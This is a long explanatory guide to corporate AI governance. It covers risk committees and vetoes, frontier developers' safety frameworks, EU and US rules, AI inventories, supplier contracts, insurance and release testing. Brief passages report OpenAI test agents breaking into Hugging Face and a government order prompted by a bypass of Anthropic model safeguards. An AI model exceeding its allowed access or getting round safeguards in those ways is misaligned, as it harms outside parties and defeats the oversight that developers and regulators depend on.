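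Managers can use the urgent procedure to suspend an AI system but not to approve one. A mistaken suspension costs the retailer some sales and annoys its customers, but a hurried approval could do irreversible harm. OpenAI adopted a similar default after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company now halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. Before the breach, OpenAI's responders had advised letting the test continue.

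Exceptions need to expire automatically because managers seldom have a reason to reconsider them. The retailer's stock-ordering tool ran without its accuracy test through two extensions, both of which the operations director could grant alone. Under this charter, the second extension would have needed approval from the board's audit committee, and without it the tool would have stopped.

### Power to block or power to recommend

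The retailer's committee can block a release, subject to an appeal. Many committees can only recommend, which leaves the final decision with an executive.

An executive under pressure to launch can easily ignore a committee's recommendation, especially if nobody else sees it. If the committee can block the launch, the executive has to answer its concerns. But its members then have reason to delay, because they may be blamed for approving a harmful system and get no credit for approving a useful one. In IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), a survey of 1,667 executives in charge of AI, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance work delayed action driven by AI. IBM did not report how many of those delays prevented harm. Committee approval can also make the risk owner feel less responsible, since "the committee approved it" is a tempting defence, so the charter should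 state that the risk owner still answers for the system after approval.

The best compromise for most deployers is probably an appeal to the chief executive, who can overrule an overcautious committee but has to give written reasons that directors will read. At a frontier developer, the harm could be irreversible and the chief executive may have the most to gain from a launch, so only the board should be able to lift a committee's block.

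A formal veto does not work if engineers can release a system without asking. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first disputed this account, from former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, but confirmed it after *The New York Times* published it in June 2024. A company can make such a bypass harder by having its release software block any new version that lacks a recorded approval.

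### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's main internal safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can only make recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on risks of severe harm, the group reviews test results and safeguards before the company releases any model that the policy covers. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stricter conditions. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

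"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision and decides whether to accept the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Leadership may act without the group's participation, so the group cannot stop a release by refusing to finish its review. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

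Leadership also appoints the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and picks the chair, who breaks ties and makes any final decision the group needs. A member who keeps objecting therefore depends for reappointment on the people hearing the objections. The policy has a fast track for urgent risks but sets no deadline for it, and it sets no quorum for the group.

Under the policy, employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This helps the group, because an executive who rejected its recommendation would have to expect that staff could find out. But the policy does not require leadership to tell the board each time it rejects a recommendation. The board committee may ask for reports, which helps only if it knows when to ask. A simple improvement would be to send every rejected recommendation to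 the committee's chair within a day.

The arrangement has the advantage that one identifiable person answers for each release, but how well it limits that person depends almost entirely on the board. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who joined the Safety and Security Committee in September, will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He so appears to count as the second director who serves only the nonprofit, which OpenAI had promised to have by late October.

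In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version of the policy because it considered its original 2023 approach out of date for models that can hack on their own. It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

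### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The other large developers have similar arrangements, but they differ in who makes the decision.

| Company and policy | Who reviews the risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version, rewritten in February 2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer, with the teams that test the model | The chief executive and the officer together |
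| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Safety teams, which write the case for release | An internal governance body |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Teams that assess the model and recommend a decision | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |

Anthropic relies on one officer instead of a committee. If a release needs the agreement of both the chief executive and the officer, the officer can in effect block it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. As a co-founder, he is harder to push aside than an ordinary compliance manager, but his science role also puts him close to the research whose risks he has to judge.

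Google DeepMind's arrangement is harder to assess from outside. Its safety staff must show in writing that a highly capable model's risk is acceptable, and a governance body must find their argument adequate before general release. The February 2025 version of its framework named three councils as examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. The framework does not specify how many members must attend or how they settle disagreements.

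Microsoft gives the decision to executives who run its governance programme rather than to the product's managers, so, at least formally, people with sales targets do not make it. Microsoft's ordinary internal audit and board oversight also cover the process, which makes its published arrangement the closest of the four to the three lines model.

### What the law requires of developers

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Laws in the EU, California and New York still leave that decision largely to the developer, but they regulate how the developer organises itself, and the EU does so in the most detail.

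The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories promise in Commitment 8 of the code's safety and security chapter to define responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The code divides this responsibility into four tasks: overseeing the work, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving independent assurance that the process is adequate. This division resembles the three lines model with the board added.

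The code also describes an arrangement that counts as meeting the requirement to define responsibilities:

- A committee of the board or another independent body oversees systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or product development own the risk and pass parts of it down to named managers.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person may not also run research or product development.
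- A head of internal audit or someone equivalent provides assurance.

Kaplan would fit that arrangement poorly if he were the only Anthropic executive monitoring the risk owners. Signatories also promise to give the responsible people enough resources and to encourage a healthy risk culture, for example through incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

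OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, divides the legal duties between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework does not describe a procedure for the Irish directors to stop a release that the chief executive has approved. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release, and under that framework the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations.

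California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law does not require a committee, a chief risk officer or any particular division of work. Instead, it holds the company to its own description. This gives developers an incentive to be vague, because a detailed description gives the state more to enforce.

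New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to describe their internal governance but lets them choose its form. New York goes further on supervision, with a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

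None of these rules covers a retailer that rents a chatbot. From December 2027, EU deployers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, will have to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

### How responsibility fails in practice

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports on an autumn survey that asked executives in Europe and the Gulf who in their organisation was responsible when an AI agent caused harm. The most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, came from only 17% of respondents. IBM describes this as a lack of consensus, in contrast with the 98% who said their board had formal responsibility for AI risk. But the 17% figure could be much the same even if every company had named one risk owner, because that person's job title could differ between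 companies.

IBM's other surveys are better evidence of problems inside companies. Only 61% of the executives in charge of AI said their organisation clearly defined who could make decisions about AI and applied those rules consistently. Just 18% had full control over AI investment. In June, IBM (2026) reported that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. These respondents might want more power, which could bias their answers. Still, a risk owner who cannot change a system's permissions or switch it off is held responsible for risks they can do little about. A company can test for this by having each risk owner suspend the system in a drill without asking anyone for permission.

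A manager's bonus can undermine a charter even when everyone follows it. Suppose the retailer gives its head of customer service a bonus if the chat assistant closes 80% of cases without an employee. The same manager is responsible for the assistant's risk, but each case it hands to an employee makes the bonus less likely. That manager will want a higher refund limit and fewer handovers, and may believe that customers want them too. The committee will hear about faster service and falling costs, because the bonus leads the team to collect those figures. The retailer could reduce the bonus when wrong refunds or overdue repairs exceed a limit, and have someone outside the team count them. The risk specialists' pay should not depend on the assistant's sales or savings.

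Wells Fargo, an American bank, had risk specialists and internal auditors, but its employees, under pressure from sales targets, still opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years. In 2017, an investigation by its independent directors found that the retail division's head of risk reported mainly to the executive who ran the division and set its targets, and only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer. A specialist in that position has to tell the boss that the boss's own plan is the problem. Safety specialists at an AI company who report to the head of product face the same difficulty.

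Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member of the safety committee that the company set up in May 2024. He therefore helped to oversee his own decisions. Earlier that month, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had resigned, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get enough computing power. A few months later, OpenAI replaced the safety committee with one that did not include Altman.

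Reorganisations can blur responsibility again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams took over separate risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders in these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If so, one executive can still see all the risks together, which would answer much of the criticism. But the governance framework that OpenAI had published in May listed a head of Preparedness and a head of safety systems as separate posts, and OpenAI's reply did not mention the head of Preparedness. After any such change, a company should check that every post named in its charter still exists and is filled.

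## Listing the AI in use, ranking it by risk and managing suppliers

A risk owner can answer only for systems the company knows it has. The retailer's quarterly report counted 52 AI systems, but that figure is only as accurate as the company's inventory, the single list of all the AI it uses. Inventories easily become outdated because employees sign up for AI tools on their own and software suppliers add AI features to programs the company bought years ago.

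### What an inventory entry records

Consider a second invented retailer, larger than the first, which sells in the United States and the European Union and keeps its accounts in dollars. It has built a refund agent on a rented language model. The agent handles 10,000 customer conversations a day and can issue refunds. Each conversation costs $2 less than it would with an employee, so the agent saves $20,000 a day. A serious error costs $1,500 on average, including staff time and compensation. Examples are refunding an expensive order that the customer never returned, or sending one customer's details to another. The agent's inventory entry could look like this:

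| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers questions about orders and issues refunds. It may not advise on product safety. |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service. The head of the call centre is the deputy. |
| Model and version | A rented language model, version of 3 November 2026, with the retailer's own instructions, version 14. |
| Data | Names, addresses, order history and past complaints, but no card numbers. |
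| Permissions | Reads orders and issues refunds without an employee's approval. It cannot change prices or addresses. |
| People affected | Customers in 10,000 conversations a day, and the employees who take over difficult cases. |
| Supplier | The developer's name, the contract's end date, and the date of the last test of a substitute model. |
| Risk class | High. |

Each entry should describe one use of AI rather than one model. If the retailer also uses the rented model to draft product descriptions, that use needs its own entry, because its errors do far less harm and a different manager is responsible for it. Both entries should name the model, so that when the developer changes or withdraws it, the retailer can search the inventory for every system that depends on it.

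The model and version are the details in an AI inventory that go out of date fastest. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026), technology executives put the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months, and 71% said the main reason for replacing one was that better models had arrived. They also expected their organisations to run an average of 1,661 AI agents by 2027. A large company can't keep a list of that size by hand, so it needs software to fill in the versions, and it can group agents with the same purpose, permissions and owner in one entry.

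A developer's inventory also has to include unreleased models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. For such a model, the most useful fields are its permissions, including any route to the internet, and the name of the person who can stop the test.

### Finding unapproved AI use

Unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, is when employees use AI tools that their company has not approved or does not know about. The employee at the first retailer used such a tool when pasting 1,400 customers' addresses into an outside chatbot.

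Purchasing records are the easiest place to start looking for AI in use, although they don't include free tools. Finance staff can search invoices, company-card statements and expense claims for the names of AI suppliers. A subscription at $20 or $30 a month may fall below the amount that needs a manager's approval, so expense claims can reveal more AI tools than contracts do. The search should also include existing software suppliers, because an update can add an AI assistant without a new purchase.

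Network logs, which record the internet addresses that the company's computers contact, can reveal free AI tools that employees use. Security staff compare the addresses with a list of known AI services and count the visits from each department, which is less intrusive than listing employees by name. The logs usually don't show what an employee typed, and they miss AI use on personal phones and AI features inside approved software. In some countries the company must inform or consult staff representatives before it examines such logs.

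An amnesty can fill some of the gaps. For a month, say, employees can report any AI tool they use without facing discipline, and explain what they use it for and what data they put into it. They will report more if they expect to keep a useful tool or get an approved replacement, so the company should answer each report within days. Chris Pesola, chief information officer of the engineering firm Roush, told IBM that the goal with unapproved technology was "to create visibility and a partnership" rather than to eliminate it. If an employee admits pasting customer records into a chatbot, EU law may give the company only 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, so its privacy staff should be ready before the amnesty begins.

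Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many tools remain undiscovered. Suppose purchasing records show 20 unapproved tools and employees report 30 under the amnesty, with 12 on both lists. The company has found 38 tools. Employees reported 12 of the 20 tools in the purchasing records, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all unapproved tools in use, the total is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50, so about 12 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true total is probably higher, because a free tool that employees are embarrassed to mention will appear on neither list.

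After the search, the company has to keep the list complete. The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends that no agent go into production unless it is registered, has an owner, and can be observed and stopped. Employees will find this rule harder to ignore if the IT department issues passwords only for agents that have an inventory number and the finance department pays AI invoices only if they include one.

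### IBM's survey of technology executives

Most large companies seem to have trouble keeping track of the technology their teams use. IBM's institute and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, and 70% said teams deployed technology faster than the IT department could track. More than two-thirds said business units bypassed IT to adopt AI. The organisations had average annual revenue of $14.4 billion, so the results may not apply to small companies. The 70% also reflects executives' impressions of technology in general, not a count of unlisted AI systems, and some tools that IT cannot track may be well known to the department that uses them.

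The executives reported an average of 54 AI agent incidents per organisation in the past year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. They said 17% of these, or about nine, took more than four hours to contain.

When IBM announced the study in June, it said that organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance. A built-in control works without anyone having to remember it. For example, payment software can refuse any refund above a set amount. But the 25% figure is a correlation, and IBM sells software for governing AI. Organisations with built-in controls may also have better engineers, more money or easier tasks for their agents. The institute's report warns against treating its associations as proof of cause.

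The survey also found that the organisations with built-in controls ran 16 times as many agents, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than their controls. If the 25% refers to total incidents in the same two groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about 95% fewer incidents per agent, and the controls alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. On the other hand, organisations without automatic monitoring probably miss some incidents, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. Built-in controls may well reduce incidents, but the survey is poor evidence of how much.

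### Ranking systems by risk

A company can't examine every AI system closely, so it ranks them by risk and spends most of its effort on the riskiest. The retailer could rank its systems by asking four questions about each. The last column gives its answers for the refund agent.

| Question | Low | Medium | High | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is a serious error? | Under $100 or a minor inconvenience | $100 to $10,000 | Over $10,000, an injury, or the loss of a job, loan or home | Medium: $1,500 on average |
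| Can the company reverse it? | Fully, within a day | Partly or slowly | No | Medium: it can recover some refunds but cannot recall a leaked address |
| How many people could one fault affect in a day? | Fewer than 100 | 100 to 5,000 | More than 5,000 | High: 10,000 conversations |
| What can the system do without approval? | Draft text for an employee | Take minor actions that are easy to check | Pay out money, change important records or decide about people | High: it issues refunds |

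The retailer ranks a system as high-risk if its severity is high or if any two answers are high, so the refund agent is high-risk. Its risk owner is the head of customer service, who controls the refund policy and manages the employees who would take over if the agent stopped. The engineers maintain the agent but don't decide how generous its refunds should be.

A tool that screens job applications also ranks high, even if it handles only 40 a week, because a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a job. Averaging the four answers would hide how severe that harm is. The thresholds suit a retailer, and a hospital would need different ones. At a frontier developer, severity matters most, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon belongs at the top even if only a few researchers can use it.

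The table leaves out how often errors happen. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company rarely knows the probability until it has used a system for a while, but the retailer can at least work out how many errors it can afford. Fourteen serious errors a day, or about one in every 700 conversations, would cost $21,000, which is more than the agent saves.

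The company should also rank each system as if it had no controls. Otherwise good controls would move the refund agent into a lower class, where nobody checks that the controls still work. But when managers decide whether to release the system, they should consider the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

A risk owner may prefer a lower class because it brings less paperwork, so a risk specialist should confirm the ranking. The company should also rank a system again whenever it gets a new permission. The first retailer did so when its chat assistant began issuing refunds. Even accurate rankings may not reveal a weakness that several systems share. If 20 low-risk tools depend on one model, a bad update can disrupt all of them at once.

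### The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

A company doesn't have to invent its whole method. Three published frameworks are in wide use, and they do different jobs.

| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard | Law |
| How it ranks risk | The company chooses its own scale | The company chooses a method, and an auditor examines it | The law lists the high-risk purposes |
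| Who checks | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | A certification body | National authorities and, for some systems, the EU's AI Office |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI risk management framework in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify each system, its setting and the people it affects), measure (test for risks and track them) and manage (prioritise risks and act on them). The framework also includes keeping an inventory of AI systems. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so the framework suits almost any company, but a company can also claim to follow it while doing very little.

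ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. The requirements include assessing and treating risks, and assessing the effects of AI systems, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. The certification company DQS describes an independent two-stage audit followed by periodic checks. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, advises companies to begin by comparing their own practices with the standard. A certificate applies to the management system and does not show that a particular AI system makes few errors. A company defines which of its activities the management system covers, so a buyer should check that a supplier's certificate includes the product it wants.

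The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways to qualify. The system can be a safety component in a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, such as a lift or a toy, or it can have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the list includes screening CVs, so the retailer's tool for job applications is high-risk in law as well as in the retailer's own ranking.

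The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots in *Risk levels* among the applications with few or no rules, and issuing refunds is not one of the purposes in Annex III. An agent that can lose $21,000 a day may therefore face almost no legal requirements, and a company that examined only its legally high-risk systems would overlook it.

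Some cases are harder to classify. A supplier can argue that its tool is not high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural task within a listed area. The law firm Cooley notes that the supplier must still register the tool in an EU database, where a customer can look it up. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give practical examples, but such guidelines do not bind the courts.

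### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The Act gives providers heavier duties than deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer built the refund agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name, so it is probably the agent's provider as well as its deployer. It must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, a duty that has applied to new chatbots since 2 August 2026.

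For high-risk systems, the text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a longer list of duties. Besides assigning qualified people to oversee the system, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use, and monitor how the system works
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
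- suspend the system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when a system with a purpose listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them.

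A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It can also be a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the law can require the retailer to suspend its screening tool, the retailer needs enough trained staff to review job applications without it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

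A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to install a screening tool before December 2027. It may not last long, because models last about 14 months on average and replacing one might count as a significant change. A company should ask its lawyers whether a new model alone would count.

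Since February 2025, deployers have had a duty to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments also softened this duty, so deployers now have to take measures to support that understanding but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Another amendment lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when other data is not enough, under strict safeguards. The retailer could use this exception to check whether its screening tool rejects one group more often than another.

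### What to ask of suppliers

Most deployers cannot see how a supplier trained or tested its model, so they depend on what the contract entitles them to. The National Law Review notes that third-party tools increasingly include AI, which means that purchasing staff should put these questions to ordinary software suppliers too. For the refund agent, the retailer could ask for the following:

| Subject | What the retailer asks for |
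|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice before the developer changes or retires a version, with the old version available until then. Urgent security fixes may come sooner. |
| Test results | Results on tasks like the retailer's, with the version, the date and known failures, and permission to run its own tests. |
| Logs | A searchable record of what the model received and produced, which the retailer can export and keep after the contract ends. |
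| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a breach or fault that could affect the retailer, even if nobody yet knows the cause. |
| Liability | Compensation for losses that the supplier's faults cause, up to a limit that reflects the possible loss. |
| Substitute | Help with moving data and instructions elsewhere, and no ban on running a competitor's model alongside. |

The retailer needs the 30 days' notice of model changes to repeat its tests, because a new version can be better on average and still get the returns policy wrong. It should also ask for notice of changes in data handling. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it required 30-day retention of customer data to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A customer that had promised its own clients immediate deletion would have had to renegotiate that promise or use another model.

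Liability terms often protect the customer less than they appear to. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the retailer pays $200,000 a year for its model, the losses from 134 serious errors would exceed that limit, and the contract may exclude liability for wrong answers altogether.

A large retailer can negotiate, but a shop with ten employees will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The shop can still choose a supplier that lets it stay on a fixed version. It can also run a short test every week and avoid giving the system any permission that could cause a loss the shop cannot afford.

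From December 2027, a new EU regulation will give some customers a stronger right to information from their AI suppliers. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants turns it into a high-risk system and becomes its provider under the regulation. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Purchasing staff should check for such a clause before anyone uses the chatbot for recruitment.

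### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Even a good contract cannot guarantee that a model will stay available. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the problem was serious enough to justify a recall.

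On 27 June, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

If the refund agent had relied on Fable 5, the retailer would have lost the agent for 18 full days and missed $360,000 in savings. From Saturday morning, the retailer would also have needed enough employees to handle 10,000 conversations a day. A right to 30 days' notice would have helped little, because Anthropic itself had no warning.

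A tested substitute would have helped much more. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer that had already tested one could have switched the same evening. A model from another developer offers better protection, since an order or a technical failure could affect all of one developer's models. But models respond differently to the same instructions, so the retailer has to adapt its instructions and test them in advance. It could have the substitute handle a small share of conversations all year and all of them for an hour each quarter. If the substitute answers questions well but is less reliable with refunds, employees can handle the refunds.

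The IBM institute's survey offers some indirect evidence on how easily companies could switch suppliers. Among organisations moving or planning to move work to another cloud provider, executives considered only 25% of that work easily portable. Changing a model may be easier than changing a cloud provider, but an agent that relies on one developer's special tools could be just as hard to move.

A substitute requires a second contract, more testing and another company that holds customer data, which is rarely worth it for a low-risk tool. If the product-description tool is unavailable for 18 days, employees can write the descriptions themselves. For the refund agent, the retailer can compare the yearly cost of a substitute with the $20,000 it loses on each day of an outage without one.

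A company should also retest a model that has become available again before switching back to it. Anthropic added safeguards before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, so the version that came back may have behaved differently from the one customers had tested.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance has become less certain to pay for losses that a supplier's contract does not cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower version removes coverage only for personal and advertising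 injury, and the third applies to products and completed work.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the wording, which defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. The refund agent fits that definition. Even without the exclusion, general liability insurance would not cover most of the agent's errors, because such policies do not normally cover a company's own mistaken payments. The exclusion would matter if the agent told a customer that a recalled heater was safe and the heater then started a fire.

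The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and officers, professional firms and the managers of pension plans. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI and over a company's policies and procedures on AI. The insurer could therefore refuse to pay for the defence of directors whose stockholders accuse them of failing to oversee AI. Hamilton, another insurer, has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse.

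It is not yet clear how many policies contain such exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard ones, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would cover AI for an extra premium instead. The law firm Fenwick points out that insurers treated cyberattacks in a similar way. They first covered them without meaning to, then excluded them, and later sold separate policies.

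Courts generally interpret insurance exclusions narrowly, and an insurer that excludes AI may still have to defend a lawsuit that combines AI claims with others, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. But a company may have to sue its insurer to get this cover. Before each renewal, the retailer should ask its broker in writing which policies exclude AI, whether the exclusions apply to the refund agent, and what separate cover would cost. The retailer should record the answers in the agent's inventory entry, because the risk owner may want tighter limits on the agent if its losses are uninsured.

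## Reviewing a system before release

A company that has ranked its AI systems by risk knows which ones to examine closely before they go into use. The examination ends in a release review, in which the company formally decides, on stated evidence, whether a system may go into use and on what conditions. Suppose the second retailer's refund agent has not yet served any customers. The head of customer service wants it to handle all 10,000 conversations a day, and the company's risk committee has to decide whether to allow this.

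### The steps of a review

The head of customer service and a risk specialist could fill in a record like this one, working from top to bottom.

| Step | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Define the use | The agent answers questions about orders and issues refunds, in up to 10,000 conversations a day. It gives no advice on product safety. |
| List the harms | It could refund goods that the customer never returned, pay a refund twice, show one customer's details to another, or refuse a refund that it owes. |
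| Set the pass marks | No serious error in 3,000 test conversations. At least 97% of valid refunds paid. |
| Test | Staff test the exact version that will go live, connected to a copy of the payment system. |
| Judge the controls | Staff try to get a second refund past the payment software, and time how long it takes to switch refunds off. |
| State the residual risk | Up to 10 serious errors a day, costing $15,000. |
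| Decide | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse. |
| Record what ends the approval | A new model version, new instructions, a new permission or a new country. An average of more than 10 serious errors a day over a week. In any case, six months after release. |

A company needs a reason for the pass mark it sets. The retailer bases its pass mark on the agent's break-even point, which is about 13 serious errors a day, or one in every 750 conversations. Above that rate, errors cost more than the agent saves. The test has to be large enough to show that the agent's error rate is probably below the break-even rate.

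Staff have to test the controls separately from the agent. If the agent never asks for a duplicate refund during the test, nobody learns whether the payment software would have blocked one. A tester should send a duplicate request directly to the payment software.

The residual risk is a worst-case financial loss, and the committee should not approve the agent just because that loss is smaller than the savings. If a customer's address is leaked to a stranger, the compensation the retailer pays may not cover the harm to the customer. The committee has to compare the likely harms with the board's risk appetite, which may allow a few wrong refunds a day but no leaked addresses.

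If the committee approves a system with conditions, each condition needs a named person and a date so that someone can check it. For example, someone can check whether an employee approves every refund above $200 until 1 March, but "the team will monitor the agent closely" is too vague to check. If the committee refuses approval, it should state what evidence would change its mind. Otherwise the team may fix the wrong problem, or improve its presentation without changing the agent.

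### The rule of three

Suppose the agent passes, with no serious error in 3,000 test conversations. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample can easily miss a rare error, but the retailer can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

Call the true rate of serious errors p. The chance that one conversation passes without a serious error is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all do is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

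(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The retailer can conclude that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean test, but not that there is a 95% chance the rate is below 0.1%.

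At full volume, a 0.1% error rate means 10 serious errors a day. They would cost $15,000, leaving $5,000 of the $20,000 saving. One serious error during the test would have changed the answer, because the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7 and the bound would rise to 0.16%. That is nearly 16 errors a day, which would cost about $23,700, more than the saving.

A pass mark of zero errors also rejects some good agents. An agent with a true rate of one serious error in 10,000 conversations would be well worth having, but it would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The retailer could instead test 3,600 conversations and allow one error, which keeps the bound just below the break-even point. The same agent would then fail about 5% of the time. The retailer has to choose between these plans before it starts, because adding 600 conversations after finding an error in the first 3,000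 would change the pass mark to suit the result.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent of one another. If staff wrote 300 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the bound may be nearer 3/300, or 1%, which allows 100 serious errors a day. The calculation also assumes that the people or software grading the answers notice every serious error. If they miss half, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the agent could cost the retailer $10,000 a day.

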